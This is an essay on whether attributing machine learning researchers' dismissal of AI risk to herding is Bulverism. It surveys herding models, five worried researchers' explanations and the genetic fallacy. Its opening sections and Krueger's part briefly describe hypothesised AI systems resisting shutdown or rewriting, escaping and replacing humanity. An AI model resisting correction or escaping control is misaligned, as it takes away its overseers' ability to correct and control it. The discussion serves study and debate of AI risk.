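# Is it Bulverism to explain machine learning researchers' skepticism about AI risk as herding?

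## What are the herding diagnosis and the charge of Bulverism?

Machine learning researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. AI risk skeptics think the danger is negligible, overstated or too distant to act on. Some of their worried colleagues say that skeptics dismiss the danger because the people around them do, because voicing alarm would damage their reputations, or out of loyalty to the field. This explanation is the herding diagnosis. Critics answer that it is Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining what led them to the error, without showing that they are wrong.

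### The argument over catastrophic risk

The argument for AI risk is roughly that developers train an AI system until its behavior looks right, rather than writing down its goals, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they wanted in ways that training never exposed. This difference would be a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in one that plans better than people do, because almost any goal gives the system a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, since either would keep it from reaching the goal. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or conscious. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish summarizes one scenario of this kind, in which people either align AI models with human values and live in a rapidly advancing society alongside systems far more intelligent than themselves, or fail to align them and are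 replaced by AI.

Skeptics object to this argument in different ways. Some think that machines of the required ability are decades away, if they ever come. Some hold that AI systems are and will remain tools, with no aims of their own and so no reason to resist correction. Others point out that the machines run on hardware that people own and can unplug. Still others argue that misinformation or lost jobs deserve the attention that speculative disasters now get. This last objection is about priorities, so a person could make it and still accept that the argument for risk is sound.

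Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out a detailed skeptical position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, with people and organizations mostly keeping control. They complain that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They present their picture as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do real damage if AI turns out to be normal. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, takes the essay to imply that even if superintelligence does arrive one day, whatever people do now to prepare for it will prove misdirected.

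Anyone can assess these claims without knowing anything about the careers of the people who make them. The herding diagnosis is instead about how so many researchers came to agree with the claims.

### Four kinds of herding

Herding means adopting or voicing a view because others in the group do, rather than because of one's own assessment of the evidence. In the early 1990s, several economists showed that herding can be rational, although the word makes it sound stupid.

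Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines a hundred people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favor B, but the one person whose hint favors A arrives first and goes into A. The second person can infer that hint from his choice. It cancels her own hint for B, leaving her with the initial 51 percent, so she goes into A too. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up in A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

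This is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy earlier choices, so agreement among many people can reflect only a few independent judgments. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives an example closer to academic life. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper should lean toward rejecting it, since she cannot judge its quality perfectly and the other referee may have seen something she missed. A third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further toward rejection.

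They also calculated how often the crowd is wrong. In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worth having as not. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, and tosses a coin when the evidence balances. If the first two people adopt, the third adopts even against her own signal, and so does everyone after her. Once a cascade has formed, the chance that it is correct is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, the cascade is right about 75 percent of the time, so the agreement of a thousand people in a cascade is only slightly more reliable than one person's signal. If those thousand people each reported their own signal, the majority would almost always be right.

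The model assumes that people see each other's choices but not the signals behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if the signals are public too, enough contrary ones will eventually change the crowd's choice. Researchers publish their reasons, which ought to protect them from staying with a mistaken view. But a specialist in computer vision may know only her colleagues' conclusions about catastrophic risk and not their reasons, in which case she lacks this protection. A cascade also rests on so little information that a small piece of public news can reverse it, whereas one would expect a consensus built on a thousand separate assessments to be more stable.

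In reputational herding, by contrast, people voice the common view because being wrong alone would damage their reputations more than being wrong together. A fund manager who buys the same share as her rivals can say, if the price collapses, that everybody missed it. If she loses money on a different share, she looks bad at her job. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled this situation and found that managers may mimic each other and ignore substantive private information. This is rational for the managers because they care about their standing in the labor market, though it is wasteful for society.

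The original model assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so that two managers who disagree both look less able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in a special case, herding occurs without this assumption. They also showed that cascades and reputational herding can each occur without the other, so evidence of career pressure in a field is not evidence of a cascade there. It is not obvious either who should feel the pressure most. Unlike earlier research, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, predicts that people of high standing herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad call.

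Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt a view that they believe most others hold. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, gives the example of confused students who keep their hands down for fear of asking something stupid. Each of them sees no other hands raised and concludes that everyone else has understood. Miller also recounts one of the earliest studies, from around 1930, in which Daniel Katz surveyed college students. Most white fraternity members told him that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they wrongly believed that they were in the minority, and most consistently voted to keep racial minorities out.

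Such errors often arise because some members of a group are more visible than others. Students at Vassar College, a liberal institution, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, and the researcher who found this attributed it to a vocal and conspicuous minority on campus. Machine learning researchers could misjudge opinion in their field in the same way if its best-known members hold firm views on AI risk, in either direction.

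The last mechanism, self-censorship, is withholding or softening one's real view because one expects that expressing it would harm one's social standing or career. An employee who thinks a reorganization is a mistake but says nothing when the boss presents it is censoring himself. If he joins in the applause, he is also engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one he privately holds. Kuran distinguishes this from self-censorship because it gives others false information instead of only withholding information. Either can contribute to pluralistic ignorance, since colleagues can judge his view only by his silence or applause.

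### Who believes what they say

These mechanisms differ in whether people believe what they say, so detecting each one requires different evidence. Someone in a cascade believes her stated view and would give the same answer anonymously, so a confidential survey that asks only for her opinion cannot detect the cascade. An investigator would have to ask how she reached her view and how many of the people she relied on had looked into the question themselves.

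Reputational herding and self-censorship make what people say differ from what they think, so anonymity should help reveal them. If researchers sound more worried in confidence than they do on a conference stage, something is holding them back in public. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake in second-order belief, the belief about what other people believe. People who make this mistake may be frank about their own doubts when asked, so testing for it requires asking them both what they think and what they think their colleagues think. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, treats the comparison between the two answers as what any such test has to measure.

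Kuran argues that insincere agreement can become sincere over time, because when one generation hides its doubts, the next hears only the publicly stated view and comes to believe it. A field could in principle contain older researchers who once hid their doubts and younger ones who have none, all expressing the same view.

A researcher's report that she kept quiet about her fears is therefore evidence of self-censorship, and perhaps of pluralistic ignorance, but it is not evidence that her openly skeptical colleagues are insincere. She is not a skeptic herself, though others may have counted her as one. Each of these mechanisms could just as well produce alarm, since a research group in which everybody expects disaster can also form a cascade or punish a member who doubts.

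### Ezekiel Bulver and the triangle

Lewis coined the word Bulverism in a 1941 essay for the practice of assuming that people are wrong and explaining how they came to be so, instead of showing that they are wrong. In a passage that Futility Closet reprints, he credits the method to an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who overheard his parents arguing when he was five. His father had said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that refuting people is unnecessary.

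Lewis's example is a good one because the father is right. Two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and anyone can prove it. Even if he said so because he was a man, the theorem would still be true. Inferring that his belief is false from its origin would be the genetic fallacy, and Bulver's mother assumes it is false without even making that inference. Lewis's rule was that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong.

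The rule depends on distinguishing object-level arguments, which address the question itself (here, whether advanced AI is dangerous), from arguments about the people who hold views on it. Worried researchers have made many object-level arguments. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses one at a time, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, identifies predictions about forecasting and persuasion that it says have already been falsified or soon will be. Whatever their merits, these replies are not Bulverism, because they would succeed or fail in the same way if Narayanan and Kapoor had written anonymously.

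The claim that machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk because their colleagues do is about the researchers, and nothing about the danger of AI follows from it directly. It might still affect how much an outsider should trust the researchers' agreement, as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliably they formed their belief.

Critics of the herding diagnosis complain that it evades the skeptics' reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly and that people will keep control of it. To these critics, answering that argument with a remark about professional norms is Bulverism, because it explains why someone holds a view without showing that the view is wrong. Critics also complain that nothing could refute the diagnosis, so the fact that it fits a researcher's behavior is no reason to believe it. If she says she fears no one's disapproval and reached her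 view alone, a determined defender of the diagnosis can reply that conformists always say so. The defender can also say that she followed her peers if she has changed her mind, or that pressure from them stopped her if she hasn't.

Defenders of the herding diagnosis reply that they are not guessing about the social pressure, because researchers themselves report hiding their views. They also say that many skeptics have never engaged with the arguments for risk. A researcher who dismissed the danger without looking at the case for it has given no reasons for critics to evade, so it is fair to ask where her confidence came from.

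## What have worried researchers said about why their colleagues dismiss the risk?

Between 2017 and 2023, five researchers who feared an AI catastrophe each published an explanation of why so many of their colleagues did not. There is no official version of the herding diagnosis, and the five blamed different things, from a wish for applause to the pain of doubting one's own life's work. Only some of these are herding in the strict sense. The charge of Bulverism depends on how far each researcher answered the skeptics' arguments besides explaining the skepticism, and they differed in this too.

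### The panel that fell silent

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what people were waiting for when they said it was too early for useful safety work because artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental task, was so far away. He argued that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is. Yet people ignore smoke, as in a well-known experiment with students in a smoke-filled room, and obey alarms, because nobody looks foolish for leaving once an alarm rings. He predicted that there would be no comparable signal for AGI. The signs would stay arguable until the end, and researchers who mistook a fear of looking silly for honest uncertainty would keep waiting.

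Yudkowsky's most memorable evidence came from a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by having a program work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60 percent. Within months researchers had raised this to about 70 percent, which didn't refute the prediction but came much closer to doing so.

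Yudkowsky concluded that the earlier talk of distant AGI had been "socially desirable verbal behavior," meant to deflate hype and win some applause. He reasoned that anyone who understands AI progress well enough to rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to rule out much lesser achievements for the next two years. The panelists couldn't, so he doubted that their confidence came from any model of future progress.

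The question was harder than it looks. Anyone on that panel could have named something AI wouldn't do in two years, but to name the *least* impressive such thing, they had to judge exactly where the limit of AI's abilities would be. Even an expert with a sound long-range view might hesitate to do that, just as a climatologist can be certain that July will be warmer than January and still not want to name the first day above 25 degrees. Yudkowsky also suggested, half joking, that the panelists were silent because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was there, and everyone knew that if they named something too easy, he would have his company do it.

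The silence does support a narrower claim, that the panelists had sounded surer about AGI than their grasp of the subject justified. It doesn't show why they sounded so sure, since people are overconfident about many things even when no one is listening.

His second piece of evidence has the same weakness. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. When they asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance within 121 years. When they instead asked a random subset about every *task*, it was 44 years. Yudkowsky thought the respondents were guessing at what sounded right. But readers pointed out in the comments on his essay that people asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when one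 they expected to be automated especially late would be. After that, they would naturally put "all occupations" later still. The forecasts were flimsy, but the difference between them isn't evidence that the respondents feared what colleagues might think.

Yudkowsky also spent much of the essay on people's reasons for thinking AGI distant. He listed three that heads of AI labs and others had given in popular articles, and he answered each. If he hadn't, he would have had little defense against the charge of Bulverism.

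Some researchers said they had no idea how to build artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people on the verge of success have often felt the same. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first airplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Other researchers said the public didn't appreciate how much work it took to get current systems to do anything. Yudkowsky thought this would always be true at the frontier, and that better tools soon make the same work easy. By his estimate, one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

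The third reason was that the systems that researchers worked with every day were still stupid. His answer to this was the weakest. He said, in effect, that anyone who waits for a machine to seem smart in conversation will wait until AGI has already arrived. That now looks wrong, because within about five years chatbots were holding impressive conversations and few people called them AGI.

These replies show that three common grounds for confidence were weak, even if every panelist was sincere. They don't show that AGI was near, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to know that it was.

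### Russell and the AI100 sentence

Stuart Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) is mostly refutation too. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, adapted the article from his book *Human Compatible*, and he names the people whose objections he answers. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from people. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, had likened worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to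 start working on the problem.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay running.

In the middle of this, Russell speculates about the motives behind one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 had asked seventeen experts to describe AI's likely effects on a typical North American city by 2030, and they wrote that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

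Russell was astonished because, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He writes that the panel gave "no arguments or evidence whatever," and he suspects the claim came mainly from "tribalism," an instinct to unite against what looked like attacks on AI. He also finds it odd to defend a field by saying it will never reach its goal.

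Russell is right on the main point. The panel made its remark about impossibility in passing, in an opening paragraph about films and novels, and offered no argument for it. The panel did give reasons for a more modest claim, that AI was no *imminent* threat. It said that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon, and that every existing system was specialized and had taken years of careful work. When the report appeared in 2016, Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat and objected only to the implication that there was no long-term risk. He also overstates the panel's remark. The panel wrote that robots like those in the movies were "probably" impossible, and he turns this into the view that human-level AI is impossible.

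A duller explanation than tribalism is that the line about movie robots was careless. Seventeen people were writing on a tight schedule and drafted several sections in one day at a conference. They wanted to replace science fiction with something sober, and they could easily have let such a line through.

But the panel clearly cared how the public saw the field. Its members warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground. Russell doesn't mention this passage, though it is better evidence that researchers were uniting to defend their field than the sentence he quotes. Still, people who worry about their field's reputation can sincerely believe what they write.

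Oren Etzioni, one of the seventeen, attributed fear of AI to ignorance of what a new technology will do to people's livelihoods and sense of self, and compared the fearful to weavers who threw their shoes into the looms. Russell calls this a "classic ad hominem argument," though not long before he had suspected Etzioni's panel of tribalism. He still answers it, by listing people who had raised concerns and could hardly have been ignorant about computers, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky. In Russell's defense, he refuted the skeptics' arguments wherever he found any, and looked for a motive in the one case where nobody had given him an argument.

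AI100 changed its tone within five years. Its *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) said that the prospect of losing meaningful control over AI systems becomes more concerning as the systems grow more capable. It also pointed to research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives that are easy to get wrong, which is the change Russell had been demanding. If loyalty to the field produced the 2016 sentence, that influence on the project didn't last.

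### Krueger's ten years in the field

Like Russell, David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suspected a social cause, but for the attitude of a whole profession rather than for one statement. His column ran in *New Scientist* in April 2023 as *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* and also under the title *Facing AI extinction*. Before he entered the field, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about them. After ten years in the field, he had come to believe that the main reasons were "actually cultural and historical."

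After several cycles of AI hype that came to nothing, most researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had settled for narrower goals such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers themselves were often ignorant of the arguments. It didn't help that no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone.

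Some of this history is to the researchers' credit. Repeated failure to build a general intelligence is evidence that building one is hard, and people who lower their ambitions after such failures are learning from experience. The habit counts against them only if it outlasted the evidence. Krueger thinks it did, because deep learning transformed the field's prospects after 2012 and researchers kept the habit. That is plausible, and it would be a defect in how the field formed its opinion.

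His evidence, however, is a decade of conversations that nobody else can inspect. In Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026), he also recalls that he had found the case for risk "pretty compelling" before he met any of the experts, and people who already think an argument is sound tend to find the replies to it weak. He does say that he was open to learning that it was all nonsense, and that he joined the field partly to hear what the experts thought. But his claim has become stronger since 2023, when he said that researchers were often ignorant of the arguments. In the interview he says that nobody in the field was really thinking about the problem or had good counterarguments, which would be hard to establish for a field of thousands.

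In his short magazine column, Krueger also argued that the danger is real. He wrote that human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources and drive many of them extinct, and that AI systems could do the same to people. He answered skeptics who expect AI to remain a tool by saying that many people might choose to deploy a system with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone.

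Krueger's column answers real objections, but only a few. He had given a longer list elsewhere of the rules of thumb that lead researchers to dismiss the risk. A skeptic who thought in 2023 that human-level AI was a century away would have learned from the column how Krueger explained her opinion, but would have found almost nothing to show that it was wrong.

### Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was once a skeptic himself. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) is largely about his change of mind. He had been doing research since 1986, and he read a draft of Russell's book before it came out in 2019. He says he followed the argument but hadn't digested emotionally what it meant for him and his career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from the risk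 of catastrophe.

In his account, people want to believe that their work does good. It hurts to think that it may be contributing to something hugely destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is motivated reasoning, and it doesn't require disapproval from colleagues, so a survey of what researchers dare to say in front of each other would not detect it.

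Bengio also says in the same post that he believed the arguments against worrying. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain great benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought the eventual technology would probably look quite different from current methods, so he saw little chance of designing safeguards in advance. Many of his colleagues thought the same, and people who believe all this have no need to avoid thinking about the risk.

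Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 reasoned better still, apparently through more computing power and training, without a new design principle. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that machines at the human level would quickly surpass it, because computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

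If Bengio had dismissed the risk only to protect his self-regard, ChatGPT should not have changed his mind. It should even have made him more resistant, since his life's work now seemed more dangerous. He changed his mind when one of his premises failed, which suggests that the premise had mattered to him. Yet Russell's book had already given him an argument for starting early even if the danger was decades off, and he had carried on as before. In 2019 he may have been avoiding an uncomfortable thought, or he may have considered the problem too distant to be urgent. He may be unable to tell which from memory, particularly now that his old position looks so bad to him. Either way, ChatGPT was for him something close to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never ring, though it didn't alarm many of his colleagues.

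Bengio asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty. He thinks someone who is sure of doom is as closed-minded as someone who ridicules the worry as science fiction.

### Yampolskiy's cure for denial

Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) is much less even-handed. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares dismissing AI risk to denying climate change, and he defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He calls people who see no danger even in existing systems deniers, but he accepts "skepticism" as a fair word for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. He still aims to find the root causes of skepticism and reduce it, at least among AI researchers.

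He lists many causes. Some skeptics know little about AI, and others are experts in a branch of it that has nothing to do with safety. Some belong to skeptics' organizations and question everything by profession. Many haven't read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Researchers and companies also have careers and fortunes that depend on AI, and he likens them to the tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Little of this is herding, since a researcher with stock options, for example, has a motive to play down the danger whatever her colleagues think.

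He supports the list mostly by analogy, but he also offers one piece of testimony. After he co-wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted the authors, worried that such a publication might hurt funding for AI research. This is the kind of social pressure that would support the herding diagnosis. But the researchers applied it to someone who was already alarmed, so it helps explain why worried people might keep quiet more than why skeptics doubt the risk.

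Yampolskiy answers about thirty-five objections, more than any of the other four, but he usually gives each one only a few sentences. When skeptics say that people can always turn a dangerous AI off, he replies that nobody can simply turn off computer viruses, which he regards as very weak malevolent AIs. When they say that superintelligence is impossible, he replies that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against skepticism. A careful skeptic would want more than this, and the second reply could justify precautions against almost anything. He dismisses some other arguments as too weak to be worth describing.

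He also writes that a sharp person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. That implies almost every skeptic is dull, biased or badly read, rather than an informed person who considered the arguments and disagreed. This part of the paper is close to Bulverism, even though the paper also replies to skeptics' arguments.

Readers who discussed a draft online also complained that Yampolskiy appeals to authority only when it agrees with him. He faults deniers for contradicting an expert consensus. But when skeptics point out that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote, and that 2 + 2 = 5 would be false even if every mathematician believed it. He could reply that safety researchers are the relevant experts, as oncologists are on cancer, a comparison he makes himself. One reader answered this by pointing to selection bias.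 People tend to go into AI safety because the danger already worries them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among oncologists would be.

Yampolskiy's main remedy is education, but he also borrows a list of measures against misinformation from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. One of them is to damage the reputations of people who spread misinformation. If researchers already shade what they say about AI to protect their reputations, threatening their reputations for dismissing the risk would make their statements even less informative. Other suggestions are more promising, such as asking juries of scientists from unrelated fields to weigh the evidence. Yampolskiy also discloses that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

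### Where the five stand now

All five remain worried. Yudkowsky co-wrote *The Problem* (2025) with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and other MIRI writers. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly the field's current understanding and methods. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still complain that some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns without much of a counterargument. But they say that readers who want to know which experts are right have to evaluate the arguments, which was also Lewis's rule.

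Russell and Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, a few months earlier to work on safer kinds of AI. In a 2021 paper, Yampolskiy used the term "AI safety skeptics" for people who accept the risk but doubt that anyone can make advanced AI safe. He has since become one of the best known of these skeptics, arguing in a 2024 book and in many interviews that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

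Krueger now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. He told Mattila that human extinction is more likely than not on the current trajectory. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* that Krueger welcomed the call but thought it far too weak, and demanded an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI.

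That episode is a reason to think the diagnoses are out of date. In 2017, a researcher who dismissed the risk of catastrophe could count on the approval of many prominent people in the field. One who dismisses it now is contradicting the heads of some of the field's richest companies, so anyone who attributes her skepticism to loyalty or fear for her reputation needs new evidence that social pressure still favors skepticism.

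### How much rests on social causes

A rough way to compare the five is to remove everything they wrote about their colleagues' motives and see how much argument is left. The table starts with the diagnosis that relies most on social causes alone. The order is a matter of judgment, and Krueger is at the top partly because a magazine column has little room for argument.

| Author | What he blames | Evidence for it | What is left without it |
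|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger (2023) | A culture shaped by past hype and quick to dismiss outsiders | Ten years of personal experience | An analogy with extinct species and a reply to the "tools" objection |
| Yampolskiy (2021) | Ignorance, conflicts of interest and bias | Analogies with tobacco and climate denial, and one anecdote about funding | Short replies to about thirty-five objections |
| Yudkowsky (2017) | A wish to say what an audience approves of | The silent panel and a survey with two inconsistent answers | A long argument that nobody can confidently call AGI distant |
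| Russell (2019) | Tribalism, as the suspected cause of one statement | The lack of any argument for that statement | Detailed replies to nearly all the objections he discusses |
| Bengio (2023) | His own wish to think well of his work | His memory of what he felt | The reasons he once believed and the evidence that changed his mind |

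## When is explaining an opponent's belief a fallacy?

Lewis had no objection to explaining why someone is mistaken, as long as the mistake had been shown first. In his example, he does his accounts and finds that he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect him of wishful thinking. You can't learn whether the money is there by studying his psychology. You have to check the figures yourself. If they are correct, his wishes are irrelevant. If he made a mistake, it makes sense to ask why, and wishful thinking may well be the answer.

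Lewis was arguing mainly with followers of Freud and Marx, who traced people's opinions to unconscious wishes or class interests. He asked them whether this made all thinking suspect or only some of it. If all thinking is suspect, so are the theories of Freud and Marx. If only some is, somebody has to work out which, and Lewis thought the only way to do that was to examine the arguments.

Lewis also pointed out that anyone can use this method. Critics of Christianity said that a comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. Lewis agreed, but added that a modern man who has dropped the old morality has just as good a reason to convince himself that nobody will ever call him to account. Both motives may be real, but we can't learn from them whether God exists. Lewis wrote that once each side uses the method against the other, "between the two reason itself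 is discredited."

Much the same fear has been used to explain both alarm about AI and dismissal of it. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Oren Etzioni, who traces the alarm to "our fears of becoming irrelevant in the world." Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who suggests that a similar fear makes people dismiss superintelligence. Baum reasons that it is hard to feel good about yourself if computers are about to supersede you, so some people will reject the idea even if it is true. Both explanations may be right about some people, but if you knew only that someone feared becoming obsolete, you couldn't tell which view she held.

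Lewis's bank balance differs from AI risk because anyone who can add can check it. Nobody can yet settle so directly whether advanced AI would escape human control, and most people who need an opinion can't follow the technical arguments. If you couldn't check Lewis's sum and had to rely on his word, it would matter a good deal whether something, such as being drunk, had made him likely to get it wrong.

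Even in mathematics, how someone came to a belief can affect how far they should trust it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines that he has just proved a surprising theorem and wonders whether he can trust his proof. He usually gets proofs right, which is reassuring. If somebody then reminds him that he wrote this one under great stress, or under pressure to publish, he should rely less on his feeling that the proof is sound, although the reminder doesn't change whether it is.

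### Bulverism and its relatives

Bulverism overlaps with several older fallacies, and people in the AI debate use the names loosely. A circumstantial ad hominem rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, usually an interest she has, as when a listener ignores a researcher's reassurances because the researcher owns shares in an AI company. The genetic fallacy is wider because it also covers origins that aren't motives. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of someone who rejects a senator's reasons because the senator got her idea from a dream. Klement notes that textbooks disagree about whether the genetic fallacy is a kind of ad hominem, and whether it includes *praising* a belief for its origin as well as condemning it.

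The philosopher Antony Flew named a related move, the subject/motive shift, in which someone turns from whether there are good reasons to believe something to what motives people have for believing it. Thouless, in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*, lists a similar dishonest trick, "attributing prejudices or motives to one's opponent." A person can make Flew's shift without assuming, as Bulver does, that an opponent is wrong. For example, if a reporter asks a panelist whether AI is dangerous, and he talks about why audiences enjoy disaster films, he has only dodged the question.

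These fallacies all confuse how people came to a belief with what justifies it. According to *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010), philosophers have widely accepted that distinction since Hans Reichenbach drew it in a 1938 book. Klement illustrates it with a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose the election. It doesn't follow that her position is wrong. If taking it had instead lost her campaign donations, people might admire her, but it wouldn't follow that she was right. Similarly, a researcher who risks her career by warning about AI is probably sincere and may be brave, but that doesn't make her warning correct.

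### Three things a social explanation might establish

Someone who says that researchers dismiss AI risk because their colleagues do may mean that the skeptics are therefore wrong, that the number of skeptics is weak evidence that they are right, or that herding explains a mistake the speaker has already demonstrated.

Even if the herding were certain, it would be a fallacy to conclude that the skeptics are wrong. Klement explains why with the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. It is a bad source of beliefs, but it is right about half the time, so learning that your friend consulted one gives you no reason to think his belief is false. You would have a reason if his source were wrong much more often than right, but such sources are rare. Klement's example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Researchers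 who copy their colleagues are unlike that teenager, because they are right whenever the colleagues they copy are right.

The conclusion that the number of skeptics is weak evidence for their view is much easier to defend. People often argue that something is true because many others believe it. Nearly everyone believes in physical objects, for instance, and the best explanation seems to be that physical objects caused the belief. Klement points out that anyone who argues like this has made the cause of the belief part of the argument, so an opponent may suggest a different cause. If a Christian argues that the Gospels must be broadly true because whole communities have accepted them for so long, a critic may answer that pressure to conform explains this better. The critic might be mistaken, and even if he is right, he hasn't shown that Christianity is false. But he has committed no fallacy,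 because he has responded to the argument the Christian made.

Skeptics about AI risk do appeal to the number of experts who agree with them. In the subtitle of a 2016 article, Etzioni claimed that few of "the people who should really know" thought AI was a threat to humanity. The article criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worrying. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent had chosen "more than 25 years." Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had never asked the researchers about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was extremely worried. They also noted that Bostrom had asked leading researchers about the danger, and that more than half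 of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

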